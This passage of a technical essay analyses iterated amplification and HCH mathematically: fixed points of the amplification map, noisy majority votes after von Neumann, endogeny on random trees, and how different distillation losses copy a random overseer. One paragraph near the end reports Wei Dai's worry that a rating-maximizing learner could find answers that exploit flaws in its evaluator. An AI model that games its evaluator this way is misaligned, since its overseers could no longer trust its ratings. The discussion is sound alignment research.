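If (1 − α)k is below 1, T is a *contraction*. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, and iterating T from any starting policy converges to it. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that at least one fixed point exists. For a human who asks three subquestions and answers alone 80% of the time, the factor is 0.6, and ten rounds reduce any initial difference to at most about 0.006.

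Spencer and Podder use this coupling for random trees, with the mean number of children as the contraction factor. In the argument above, the factor (1 − α)k is also the mean number of subquestions, if the human decides whether to answer alone before asking any. The contraction condition is then nearly the same as the condition for the tree to be finite, but it also shows how fast the iteration converges. It also covers a human who always asks k subquestions and then ignores all the replies with probability α.

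To guarantee a single fixed point this way, a human who asks three subquestions has to disregard the copies more than two thirds of the time, and one who asks ten has to disregard them more than nine times out of ten. A human who did this would get little out of amplification.

T can contract without meeting this condition. Spencer and Podder show that for a large class of questions about the tree itself, enough rounds make all policies converge even when the mean number of children is above 1. One example is whether anybody in the tree asks exactly one subquestion. Each person knows how many subquestions they asked, and answers yes if they asked exactly one or if any reply is yes. Because every level adds new information, the bottom level's answers hardly affect the result. By contrast, nobody in the tree can directly observe whether it is infinite, so each person can only pass on the copies'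 answers, and two fixed points remain once the mean is above 1.

### At most one subquestion

If the human never asks more than one subquestion, the policy enters each transcript at most once, so T is linear. For a yes/no question, let u be the probability that the human says yes after a copy says no, and v the probability of yes after a copy says yes. Both include the cases where the human ignores the copy. Then

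T(p) = u + (v − u)p,

and the fixed point is u/(1 − v + u). Each round multiplies the distance from it by v − u. There is only one fixed point unless v − u = 1, in which case the human always repeats the copy.

This is the Markov chain case, in which the tree is a line. Ought calls a similar arrangement "iteration". Each worker gets the question and the previous worker's partial answer, and tries to improve on it. If there are two possible answers, and the workers all behave alike and sometimes change either one to the other, the influence of the first draft shrinks by the same factor with each worker.

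Very small probabilities can then determine the result. Suppose the human nearly always repeats what the copy says about whether God exists, but changes a no to a yes 1% of the time and a yes to a no 2% of the time. The unique fixed point is a yes rate of one third. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is two thirds. To predict where training ends, the trainers would have to know the ratio of the probabilities of two rare events. Early rounds would reveal little about the endpoint, since each round removes only 3% of the remaining distance to it.

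A unique fixed point can also be the bad one. If a human always repeats the universal answer after seeing it, and comes up with it unprompted one time in a hundred, the only fixed point is to give the universal answer every time. A model that starts out never giving that answer will give it 63% of the time after 100 rounds.

With more than two possible answers, a Markov chain has several fixed points only if there are at least two separate groups of answers that the human never leaves once in them. If human error can eventually lead from any answer to any other, there is only one fixed point.

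### The three-copy vote

The three-copy vote is the smallest case in which the copies can correct each other's errors, and T is no longer linear. With misreport rate ε,

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Subtracting p and factoring gives

p′ − p = (1 − 2p)[ε − (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)].

One fixed point is always ½. The others must satisfy p(1 − p) = ε/(1 − 2ε). Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, they exist only if ε/(1 − 2ε) is at most ¼, which means that ε is at most 1/6. They are

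p = ½ ± ½√((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

For ε = 0.05, the three fixed points are 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

The slope of the curve, 6(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), determines whether each fixed point is stable. At ½ the slope is 1.5(1 − 2ε), or 1.35 for ε = 0.05, so each round increases a small distance from ½ by about a third. At the outer two fixed points the slope is exactly 6ε, or 0.3, so each round shrinks a small distance by more than two thirds. A model that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.633, 0.676, 0.727, 0.786 and 0.844 on its way to 0.941. A model that starts at 0.4 falls toward 0.059 at the same rate.

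At ε = 1/6 the two outer fixed points merge with the middle one, and from there on ½ is the only fixed point. It is stable, and every starting policy converges to it. With ε = 0.2, a model that starts with a 0.9 probability of answering yes goes to 0.78, 0.73, 0.69 and 0.66 in the next four rounds, and eventually answers yes half the time. This fixed point is uninformative because it is the same for every question, regardless of the starting policy.

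This equation is much older than iterated amplification. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) wanted to build dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. He proposed running three copies of a machine and passing their outputs to a component that reports the majority but errs with probability ε. If ε is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error at a stable level, which is about 10% when ε is 8%. From 1/6 upward, the output "degenerates to total irrelevance".

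Von Neumann's analysis also shows that a vote on a single question is a favorable case. When the three inputs answer different questions and all of them have to be right, their errors add up instead of canceling. A machine that computes something has to alternate such steps with votes, which lowers the limit on ε for his construction from about 17% to 0.73%. People who break a question into different parts face the same problem, so the threshold of 1/6 is probably optimistic for them. His method also roughly triples the number of components with each level of depth, which he considered impractical. Distillation avoids this growth because one trained model replaces the whole tree below it.

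Asking more copies raises the threshold. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's result to a vote of any odd number of copies by finding the misreport rate at which the slope at ½ falls to 1.

| Copies in the vote | Misreport rate from which only ½ remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.233 |
| 7 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 0.297 |
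| 101 | 0.438 |

With ε = 0.2, for example, five copies give two stable fixed points, at about 0.29 and 0.71, while three copies give only one, at 0.5, which the process approaches wherever it starts. For any misreport rate below one half, enough copies will produce two stable fixed points. But no number of copies brings the final error below ε, because the human can still misreport the answer after consulting them.

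A cleverer rule for combining three replies would help only a little. Sun also works through a bound by the computer scientists Evans and Schulman that applies to every such rule. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the bottom-level copies say yes or all say no. After n rounds with k copies, the answer at the top contains at most [k(1 − 2ε)²]ⁿ bits of information about that toss. With three copies, this bound shrinks toward zero as n grows if ε is above about 0.21. For ε = 0.25, it falls by a quarter each round and is about 0.003 bits after 20 rounds.

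When the noise is below the threshold, iteration preserves little more than one bit of information about the starting policy. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) analyzes networks of noisy majority votes and finds that they can preserve one bit through arbitrarily many layers only if the noise is below the threshold. In the three-copy vote, that bit is whether the starting policy was above or below ½, so starting at 0.55 and starting at 0.95 lead to the same fixed point.

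The pattern is the same with more than two possible answers, though the details change. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) considers votes among any number of answers, with ties going to the earliest reply. Giving all answers equal probability is a fixed point at every noise level, and others exist only if the noise is low enough. The case of three copies and three answers, where a misreport picks one of the two other answers at random, can be calculated by hand. A policy that favors one answer can stay fixed up to ε = 2/11, or about 0.18, slightly above the yes/no threshold. At ε = 0.1, the favored answer has a probability of about 0.86.

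### Caching the votes

Caching removes the threshold altogether. All three votes are then the same reply, so

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This is the linear case again. The only fixed point is ½ for every ε strictly between 0 and ½, and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, independent answers would hold the policy at 0.941, but with cached answers a policy that starts there falls below 0.66 after ten rounds and keeps falling toward ½.

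Ought lists caching among the techniques that reduce calls to the human but don't affect what amplification can achieve in theory. However, caching does matter in a vote among random answers, because it removes the repeated work that corrects errors.

### When the human answers alone

A human who misreports the majority vote with probability ε behaves exactly like one who, with probability 2ε, ignores the vote and tosses a fair coin, since half of the tosses agree with the majority. The first term of the formula, ε, is the contribution of these coin tosses, 2ε × ½.

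Now replace the coin with the human's own judgment. Let the human answer alone with probability α, saying yes with probability r on those occasions, and otherwise report the majority correctly. Then

p′ = αr + (1 − α)(3p² − 2p³).

The table compares the coin with a human who says yes 70% of the time when answering alone.

| Share of answers that ignore the vote (α) | Fixed points with a fair coin (r = 0.5) | Fixed points with own judgment (r = 0.7) |
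|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.059, 0.5, 0.941 | 0.091, 0.442, 0.967 |
| 0.2 | 0.146, 0.5, 0.854 | 0.928 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.838 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At α = 0.4 both versions have a single fixed point. With the coin, the policy's answers at that point no longer depend on the question. With the human's own answers, the policy settles at about 0.84, which is higher than the 0.7 the human would reach alone, so the copies still contribute. It settles there from any starting point. Even a model that never says yes moves to 0.28, 0.39, 0.49, 0.57 and 0.64 in the first five iterations and eventually approaches 0.84.

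This does not follow from the general contraction condition, since (1 − α)k is 1.8, which is above 1. That condition assumes that every changed reply changes the human's answer. In a three-copy vote, one changed reply matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or at most ½. The factor for small differences is therefore at most 3 × ½ × (1 − α) = 1.5(1 − α), and the fixed point is unique whenever α is at least 1/3, whatever the human would answer alone. For the coin, α = 1/3 corresponds to von Neumann's threshold of ε = 1/6.

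If the human has a clear opinion, fewer unaided answers than that are needed to make the fixed point unique. With r = 0.7, it is unique once α is above about 0.17. If the human always says yes when answering alone, α only has to be above 1/9. Below these values, the model can settle far from the human's own view. In the table's row for α = 0.1, a model that starts below 0.442 ends up saying yes only 9% of the time, although the human alone says yes 70% of the time.

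Noise and the human's own answers can thus each force a unique fixed point, but noise does so by erasing the content of the answers. The human's answers preserve the human's opinion, which the vote amplifies whether or not it is true. If the right answer is yes and the human says yes only 30% of the time when answering alone, the unique fixed point at α = 0.4 is about 0.16.

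## Whether the humans' randomness settles the answer

A fixed point gives the frequency of each answer, but not the answer on any one occasion. Suppose an infinite tree of humans considers whether a bridge is safe, and a clerk records every random choice each human makes: which subquestions they ask, when they misreport and how their coin tosses land. The clerk does not record their replies. Could someone work out the top human's answer from this record?

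Aldous and Bandyopadhyay call a process *endogenous* if the record determines the top answer, apart from cases of probability zero. In their equation X =ᵈ g(ξ, X₁, …, X_k), the record consists of the ξ of every human in the tree. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Tail-Triviality of a Recursive Tree Process* (Bandyopadhyay, 2006) describes endogeny as "no influence of the boundary at infinity".

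Endogeny is defined for an infinite tree, but it has a finite counterpart. Suppose the tree is n levels deep and a model already at the fixed point supplies the replies at the bottom. Martin and Stasiński (2018) explain in *Minimax functions on Galton-Watson trees* that, with endogeny, the first few levels are nearly always enough to predict the top answer, however deep the rest of the tree is. Without endogeny, some uncertainty about the top answer remains even given the record of all n levels.

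A comment under paulfchristiano's post defines a version of HCH as the limit of predictions at level 1, level 2 and so on, and adds that reaching it would take infinitely many training steps. If the fixed point is endogenous, the top answer itself converges as the tree gets deeper, with the record of the humans' randomness held fixed. Otherwise, only its distribution converges.

### A unique fixed point is not enough

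For example, the contrarian with a misreport rate of 0.1 has only one fixed point, ½. The record shows who misreported, so a reader can count the reversals between the bottom and the top. The top answer equals the bottom one if the count is even and differs from it if the count is odd. But the bottom reply is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the count, so a record of any length contains no information about the top answer. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay make the same point with a human who picks one of two copies at random and sometimes reverses its reply.

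Another of their examples shows that T alone doesn't determine whether a process is endogenous. Two humans each say yes half the time whatever policy the copies follow, so T(p) = ½ for both. The first ignores the copies and reports a coin toss. The record includes the toss and therefore determines the answer.

The second human puts the question to infinitely many copies and uses von Neumann's method for getting fair tosses from a biased coin. They go through the replies in pairs, skip pairs that match, and answer with the first reply in the first pair that differs. Yes followed by no is as likely as no followed by yes, so the result is fair for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The human tosses a coin only if all the replies are the same, which has probability zero at the fixed point. The record is then useless, although T is unchanged.

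### Two trees with the same record

Aldous and Bandyopadhyay's main theorem turns endogeny into something one can calculate. The test uses two trees:

1. Give the humans in corresponding places the same randomness, so that they misreport on the same occasions and their coins land the same way.
2. Draw the bottom replies of each tree independently from the fixed-point policy.
3. Compare the two top answers.

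The fixed point is endogenous exactly when the probability that the two trees' top answers differ goes to zero as the trees get deeper. Given the record, the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution. For example, if the record leaves a 90% chance of yes, the trees disagree 18% of the time.

For the three-copy vote, let δ be the probability that corresponding humans in the two trees disagree at some level. One level up, corresponding humans misreport together or not at all, so they disagree exactly when their majorities do. If δ is small, this nearly always happens because one pair of replies differs while the other two replies, which are the same in both trees, are split between yes and no. Any of the three pairs can be the one that differs, and the other two replies are split with probability 2p(1 − p). Each level therefore multiplies a small disagreement by 6p(1 − p).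 The exact formula is

δ′ = 6p(1 − p)δ − 1.5δ² + δ³.

With ε = 0.05, p(1 − p) is 1/18 at the two stable fixed points, so the factor is 1/3. Independent replies at the bottom differ 11% of the time. The trees' answers differ 2% of the time one level up, and 0.6% and 0.2% at the next two levels. This rate shrinks toward zero as levels are added, so the record of the humans' randomness determines the answer.

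At p = 0.5 the factor is 1.5. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* gives the same factor for a tree of majority votes in which a small share of the bottom replies changes at random. If one bottom pair in a hundred differs, the top answers differ about 7% of the time after five levels and 26% after ten. If the bottom replies are independent, they differ half the time, and under the formula δ stays at ½ at every level.

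*Recursive tree processes and the mean-field limit of stochastic flows* (Mach, Sturm and Swart, 2018) shows the same pattern for a different rule. In amplification terms, the human sometimes says no without consulting any copies, and otherwise says yes if the first copy does or if the second and third both do. When the human consults often enough, there are two stable, endogenous fixed points and an unstable, non-endogenous one between them.

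### Stable fixed points that the record does not settle

These examples suggest that the stable fixed points are the endogenous ones. Martin and Stasiński prove almost exactly this for two-player games on random trees, where one player picks the lowest value and the other the highest. When the final positions are wins or losses, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is endogenous if and only if the slope there is at most 1.

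Misreports break this link. In the three-copy vote, the slope of T is 6(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), which is smaller than the disagreement factor. Misreports turn some of the additional yes answers into no, which brings two policies closer together on average. But two trees with the same record reverse the same answers, so misreports don't bring them closer together. At the outer fixed points, the disagreement factor is 6ε/(1 − 2ε), which exceeds 1 when ε is above 1/8, but those points stay stable until ε reaches 1/6. When ε is between 1/8 and 1/6, training can settle on a policy whose individual answers the record doesn't determine.

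Replacing misreports with coin tosses at twice the rate leaves T unchanged but changes the test result, because a recorded toss gives both trees the same answer even if they disagree below it.

| Human in a three-copy vote | Fixed point | Factor for small disagreements | Disagreement in very deep trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports, ε = 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Misreports, ε = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
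| Misreports, ε = 0.15 | 0.689 | 1.29 | 22% |
| Misreports, ε = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin, α = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Own judgment (yes 70% of the time), α = 0.4 | 0.838 | 0.49 | 0% |

The misreporting human with ε = 0.2 and the coin-tosser with α = 0.4 have the same answer frequencies, but the record determines all of the coin-tosser's answers and none of the misreporter's. At ε = 0.15, the record helps predict the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

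A general result by Aldous and Bandyopadhyay covers the last two rows. If changing a reply from no to yes can never change the human's answer from yes to no, then the lowest fixed point, which training reaches from a model that never says yes, is endogenous. This holds because when every bottom reply is no and we make the tree deeper while keeping the record, the top answer can switch from no to yes but never back, so it settles. A misreporting human doesn't meet the condition, because one more yes can produce a majority that the human then reverses.

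### Warren's threshold and the continuity assumption

Warren's *Dynamics and Endogeny for recursive processes on trees* gives a threshold for any process in which everyone asks two copies and the number of possible answers is finite. If one reply at the bottom changes and everything else stays the same, the probability that the change survives to the top shrinks, over many levels, by a factor ρ per level. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that gives the probabilities of moving from one pair of different answers to another. A tree with n levels has 2ⁿ bottom replies, so the expected number that could change the top answer behaves like (2ρ)ⁿ. The process is endogenous if 2ρ is below 1 and not endogenous if it is above 1. The corresponding number for the three-copy vote is 3 × 2p(1 − p), the factor found above.

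At exactly 2ρ = 1, Warren needs two further conditions to prove endogeny. Two simple humans, both with ρ = ½, show that the outcome can differ in this case. One reports the answer that two copies agree on and tosses a coin if they disagree. The other repeats the answer of one of the two copies, chosen at random. Starting from independent 50/50 replies, the first human's two trees do come to agree, but so slowly that they still disagree about 2% of the time after 100 levels. The second human's trees disagree half the time at every depth.

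Aldous and Bandyopadhyay also state their test in terms of fixed points. Let T⁽²⁾ be the map that takes the joint distribution of a pair of replies, one from each tree, to that of the pair one level up. The distribution of a pair that always agrees is a fixed point of T⁽²⁾, and endogeny implies that no other fixed point has the same frequencies of answers. Their proof of the converse assumed that T⁽²⁾ is continuous, and they asked whether this assumption was necessary. The proof built a second fixed point as the limit of a sequence of joint distributions, and without continuity the limit might not be a fixed point.

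Mach, Sturm and Swart (2018), in *A new characterization of endogeny*, showed that T⁽²⁾ doesn't need to be continuous. They draw two top answers independently given the complete infinite record. The joint distribution of these answers is already a fixed point of T⁽²⁾, and the answers always agree only if the record determines them. Bandyopadhyay told them of an earlier, unpublished solution that used the same joint distribution. With finitely many answers and a limit on subquestions, T⁽²⁾ is a polynomial and therefore continuous. The stronger theorem matters for humans who can consult infinitely many copies or choose among infinitely many answers.

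Even with these tools, it can be hard to tell whether a process is endogenous. In frozen percolation, each edge of an infinite tree opens at a random time unless it already touches an infinite open cluster, in which case it freezes. In 2000 Aldous asked whether the opening times determine which edges freeze. The 2005 survey gave a positive answer based on a proof that was later found to contain an error, and later simulations suggested the opposite. Ráth, Swart and Terpai (2019), in *Frozen percolation on the binary tree is nonendogenous*, proved that they do not. Ráth, Swart and Szőke (2021), in *A phase transition between endogeny and nonendogeny*, studied a version in which edges can freeze only at certain times, set by a parameter. This process is endogenous up to a critical value of the parameter and nonendogenous above it, but under natural conditions the distribution is unique in both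 cases.

### Four readings of a random verdict

As Martin and Stasiński stress, endogeny doesn't make the top answer insensitive to arbitrary changes at the bottom, and this limit matters for HCH. The three-copy vote is an extreme case. Majorities and misreports treat yes and no alike, so reversing every bottom reply reverses the top answer. With ε = 0.05, a model at 0.941 and a model at 0.059 therefore give opposite answers under the same record practically every time in a deep tree, so the record determines the answer only once something else has determined the fixed point.

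If there is just one fixed point, paulfchristiano's definition is precise, but it specifies a distribution. There are at least four ways to get a verdict from that distribution.

The human at the top might say yes 60% of the time when asked whether a hospital may give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients. When asked for an opening line for a speech, the human might give each of a thousand good lines 0.09% of the time and say "I don't know" the remaining 10%.

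| Reading | Ventilator | Opening line |
|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | 60% yes, 40% no | 1,001 answers with their probabilities |
| Most common answer | Yes | "I don't know" |
| Average | 0.6 | Undefined |
| One random draw | Yes or no; two draws differ 48% of the time | A good line 90% of the time |

Taking the most common answer works tolerably for the ventilator, if the hospital needs a decision, though a shift from 51% to 49% would reverse the decision. For the speech, it picks the only bad answer, which is over a hundred times as likely as any good one. Counting all the good lines as one answer solves that problem, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose the 60% who say yes consists of 35% who do so because the patient is younger and 25% who do so because she arrived first. If these count as different answers, the most common answer is no.

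Averaging the humans' answers makes sense for some numerical questions, such as how many buses a city needs, but it can also give a result nobody would defend, such as half a bridge. In the ventilator example, an average of 0.6 looks like a 60% degree of belief, but every answer may have come from a human who felt certain.

Using one random draw as the answer is fine for the speech but hard to defend for the ventilator, because a patient's life would depend on the draw. Reporting the whole distribution loses no information, and the distribution is what the equation T(p) = p describes. Always answering "yes" is usually not a fixed point, even when "yes" is the most common answer at a fixed point. But reporting the distribution leaves the hospital to decide how to act on a 60/40 split.

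### Whether a random verdict disqualifies HCH

Someone might object that HCH can't define a person's considered judgment if its answers are random. The argument has four premises:

1. A person's considered judgment on a question is a single verdict.
2. If Hugh behaves partly at random, HCH can answer the same question with yes on one occasion and no on another.
3. What differs between the occasions is Hugh's mood, or the order in which ideas occur to him, and these are not reasons for either answer.
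4. A verdict that such things could have reversed is not a considered one.

It follows that HCH doesn't define considered judgment.

*Implementing our considered judgment* keeps the person and the surroundings fixed. This avoids premise 2, but the answer still depends on an arbitrary choice of surroundings. If the definition specifies Hugh on the Thursday of his bad commute, he will reject the transit plan every time.

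Premise 3 is only partly true. Hugh's answers vary partly because he thinks of different reasons on different days, such as construction costs on one and breakdowns on another. If the tree is large enough to put both reasons in front of the human at the top and the answers still vary, the cause must be something else. Premise 4 is very strict. It would disqualify most real deliberation, including a jury's, since a jury might have decided differently if the witnesses had appeared in another order. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that a definition of enlightened judgment should set a higher standard than a jury meets.

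The most promising reply is to reject premise 1. The 60/40 distribution passes Christiano's test that more reflection changes nothing, because when Hugh consults copies of himself that say yes 60% of the time, he also says yes 60% of the time. If his reasons are balanced, a stable spread of answers accurately reflects his unsettled judgment, and a plain yes would misrepresent it.

But Hugh can also say "I can't decide", and he should often do so if his judgment is unsettled. A mixture of confident yeses and noes looks more like unreliable judgment than unsettled judgment. The spread can also be pure noise, as with the human who misreports one vote in five and ends up at 50/50 even on whether 91 is prime.

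Endogeny doesn't distinguish the good cases from the bad ones. When the coin-tosser with α = 0.4 answers, the record determines the result, but only because it contains the coin tosses. Better evidence would be a spread that varies from question to question and persists when the copies present the strongest argument for each side.

The argument therefore shows that one random draw shouldn't be treated as Hugh's considered judgment about the ventilator, but it doesn't rule out treating the whole distribution that way, provided that the spread comes from Hugh's reasons. Premise 1 is implausible for the speech, because nobody expects careful thought to single out one of a thousand good lines.

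### Fixed points and successive improvement

A stable spread may also mean only that the process has stopped improving. Demski contrasts HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor works like a market in which betting strategies trade on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities that improve as the market runs. The central requirement is that no strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

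Demski compares HCH to a freeze-frame of such a process. It amplifies one person at one moment, and that person never learns better ways to answer questions. Letting HCH consult HCH gives HCH again. A logical inductor, by contrast, provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, and Demski knows of no similar guarantee for HCH.

So a 0.6 means different things in the two settings. If a logical inductor prices a mathematical statement at 0.6 and the statement turns out to be provable, strategies that bought it make money, and the price eventually approaches 1. In a three-copy vote at the 0.059 fixed point, "yes" stays rare through any number of rounds, even if it is provably right. The reply to premise 1 relied on the distribution staying the same under more consultation, which is a much weaker property than staying the same after an attempt to find better ways of answering.

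Logical induction can't readily replace HCH, though, because Demski does not know how to use it to define an amplified version of a person. HCH needs only the person's answers to questions. A commenter replied that logical induction is trial and error, which works eventually but optimizes for its own criterion rather than for what anybody wants. The commenter described HCH as deliberation, which can keep the person's own aims but isn't guaranteed to work. Demski thought the distinction was less sharp, because deliberation also involves giving more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. Logical induction has a more basic problem with the ventilator question, because there will never be a proof to reward the strategies that bet correctly.

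## What a learner copies from a random target

In most of the calculations so far, distillation is assumed to copy the overseer's answer distribution exactly, so the fixed points of the full round, D(T(p)), are those of T. But D also depends on the loss function, the model's capacity and how the model turns probabilities into answers. Any of these can add fixed points or remove some of T's.

### Predicting the human or pleasing the human

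When paulfchristiano introduced HCH, he also defined versions that somebody could build. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts how a human would answer with access to HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the answer that a human with access to max-HCHᴬ would rate highest. Both definitions are circular, like HCH, and both describe a fixed point of the full round, but they differ in the distillation step.

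HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH because the human at every level of HCHᴾ consults P's imperfect predictions, so P's flaws enter at each one. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict worse but to be easier to build.

Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm behind it. Christiano guesses that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm but HCHᴾ probably can't. He doesn't say why, but one plausible reason is that a predictor has to reproduce the human's mistakes, while a maximizer only has to find an answer the human will recognize as good. The 2018 experiments used prediction, but for many important applications Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the overseer and train X to maximize it.

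### What each rule learns from a 60/40 split

Suppose the overseer answers the ventilator question with yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time. Language models usually train on *log loss*, which charges the model −log q for a stored answer to which it gave probability q. A model that says yes with probability q then pays, on average,

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

Suppose the overseer gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the learner gives A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The learner's expected log loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. The same calculation works for any number of answers, so with enough data and capacity, a learner trained with log loss copies the overseer's distribution.

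With less training, the result depends on whether the model learns from sampled answers or from probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) compares students trained on single labels, on the true probabilities and on noisy versions of those probabilities. Only the students trained on the true probabilities converged smoothly to the lowest possible loss, but noisy probabilities could work better than single labels. In amplification, X could therefore learn from the probabilities that H' gives to the final answers instead of from one sampled answer.

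A model trained with *squared error* learns the average of the overseer's answers. Suppose the question is how many stops a new tram line should have, and half the overseer's answers are 0 (don't build it) and half are 10. The expected loss for answering x is ½x² + ½(x − 10)², which is lowest at x = 5. The model therefore recommends five stops, although the human only ever proposed no line or a full line of ten. In the next round, every copy of the model tells the human "five", so the next policy depends on how the human reacts to that answer.

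*Greedy decoding* means that the model always gives its most probable answer. It turns 60/40 into yes every time.

A model trained to maximize approval learns to give the highest-rated answer, which may not be the most common one. Suppose the human rates "yes" at 6 out of 10 and "no" at 5, but would rate "follow the hospital's triage protocol" at 9. The model learns to recommend the protocol every time, even if no human ever thought of writing that.

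| Rule | Ventilator (60% yes, 40% no) | Tram stops (half 0, half 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes 60% of the time | 0 and 10, half the time each |
| Squared error, with yes = 1 and no = 0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Greedy decoding | Always yes | Always 0 or always 10, depending on the tie-break |
| Maximum approval | The best-rated answer | The best-rated answer |

People have disagreed about whether imitation and approval lead to different results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) argues that they correspond closely. In its imitation update, the system samples many candidate answers, has the amplified overseer rate them, and trains the model to give the highest-rated one. In its reinforcement learning update, the model samples an answer and becomes more likely to give it, in proportion to its rating. William_S concludes that both updates end at the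 highest-rated answer, given perfect distillation and unlimited computation.

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this isn't imitation. For Dai, imitation means giving the answer the overseer would give, even if the overseer only searches a little and misses the best one. Shah described the plain version, which is to ask the overseer each question many times and train on the answers. William_S answered that the human may choose to run the search, and imitation would then copy its result. That is true, but it moves the maximization from D into T, and training with log loss still copies what the overseer does.

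William_S's equivalence also holds only if ratings don't vary. Suppose answer A always gets a 7, while answer B gets a 10 half the time and a 2 the other half. The reinforcement learning update favors A, because its average is 7 and B's is 6. The search rates both answers again at each comparison, so B beats A half the time and the search is equally likely to end with either. If the search stored each answer's highest rating instead, it would almost always end with B. When the human's ratings are inconsistent, how the search handles them can matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

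Dai also worried that long training would eventually find an answer that exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets a high rating without being good. A learner trained with log loss would give such an answer only as often as the overseer does, but one trained to maximize the rating can come to give it every time. Dai suggested quantilization, which picks at random from a top-rated fraction of answers instead of always taking the highest-rated one. William_S agreed that this was a problem and hoped that the overseer could use more computation on each rating as the number of candidates grows.

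### Connections between answers

A learner that perfectly copies each answer's frequency can still lose the correlation between answers. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* treats the human as a random function from questions to answers, and examines how well an AI system could predict a collection of humans from good predictions of one. Suppose the answers to questions a and b are always either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and the predictor has no information about which. It reasonably gives each answer a 50% chance of being 1. The two real answers always add up to 1, but two independent predictions add up to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter.

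Similarly, if the predictor hasn't learned Bob's favorite color, a human who asks two copies of Bob what it is will often get two different answers, although the real Bob always gives the same one.

More training on single questions may not help. Suppose Hugh's mood affects his answers to both a and b. Each stored answer comes from one question on one day, so the data show how often each answer occurs but not which answers occur together. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* considers asking the human several questions at once, but this takes more work and helps little with large trees, where correlations among many answers matter.

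The post proposes accepting the result as a collaboration among clones of Hugh with slightly different personalities. Christiano was optimistic that this would be useful but doubted that HCH could be predicted with its correlations intact. The proposal seems reasonable for most questions, but T is then the map for a team of slightly different Hughs, and its fixed points can differ from those of the map for a single consistent Hugh.

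### Learners that cannot fit the target

A model with limited capacity can't match the overseer on every question, and the loss function then determines which errors it makes. The usual measure of mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For an overseer's distribution t and a model's distribution m, it comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σ t(a) log(t(a)/m(a)),  reverse KL = Σ m(a) log(m(a)/t(a)).

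Forward KL differs from average log loss only by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to an answer the overseer gives. Reverse KL penalizes a model for giving answers that the overseer almost never gives.

Suppose a model can't distinguish two questions about public transport, one for the north of a city and one for the south. The overseer answers the first with "bus" or "tram" equally often, and the second with "bus" or "metro" equally often. The model has to use the same distribution over answers for both questions.

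- Forward KL gives the average: bus 50%, tram 25%, metro 25%.
- Reverse KL gives bus 100%. Any probability for "tram" has an infinite penalty on the southern question, where the overseer never says it, and the same goes for "metro" in the north.

These results persist over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation. Suppose the human answers alone a tenth of the time and otherwise repeats a copy's answer. Under reverse KL, "always bus" is a fixed point, although the human keeps proposing trams for the north. Under forward KL, the only fixed point is the 50/25/25 mixture.

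We can quantify the difference with entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The overseer has one bit of entropy on each question, like a fair coin, while the mixture has 1.5 bits and "always bus" has none. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove that, for models with a standard output layer, a student at an optimum of forward KL has average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence. In the transport example, the remaining divergence is half a bit, which accounts for the mixture's extra entropy. They also found that a version of this identity held closely for the OLMo 2 language models on the data that each model had last trained on.

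A limited predictor trained on log loss therefore tends to be too random rather than overconfident. In a loop, this can remove fixed points. For example, a three-copy vote with a misreport rate of 0.1 has two stable fixed points. If the student's extra randomness reverses a further 10% of the answers, the combined misreport rate is 0.18. Because this exceeds 1/6, ½ is the only remaining fixed point, although neither the human's noise nor the student's would be enough to remove the others alone.

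Reverse KL usually errs the other way, by narrowing the student's distribution too much. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that 18.5% of a teacher's tokens (the words or word pieces it generates) had high entropy, compared with 6.8% of its student's. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that the narrowing can be worst when the teacher is uncertain, which is the case that matters for a random overseer. But Zucchet and Linderman add that the direction of KL hardly matters if the student can match the teacher and starts close to it, and that reverse KL raises entropy too if the teacher is too hard to imitate or its answers are too spread out.

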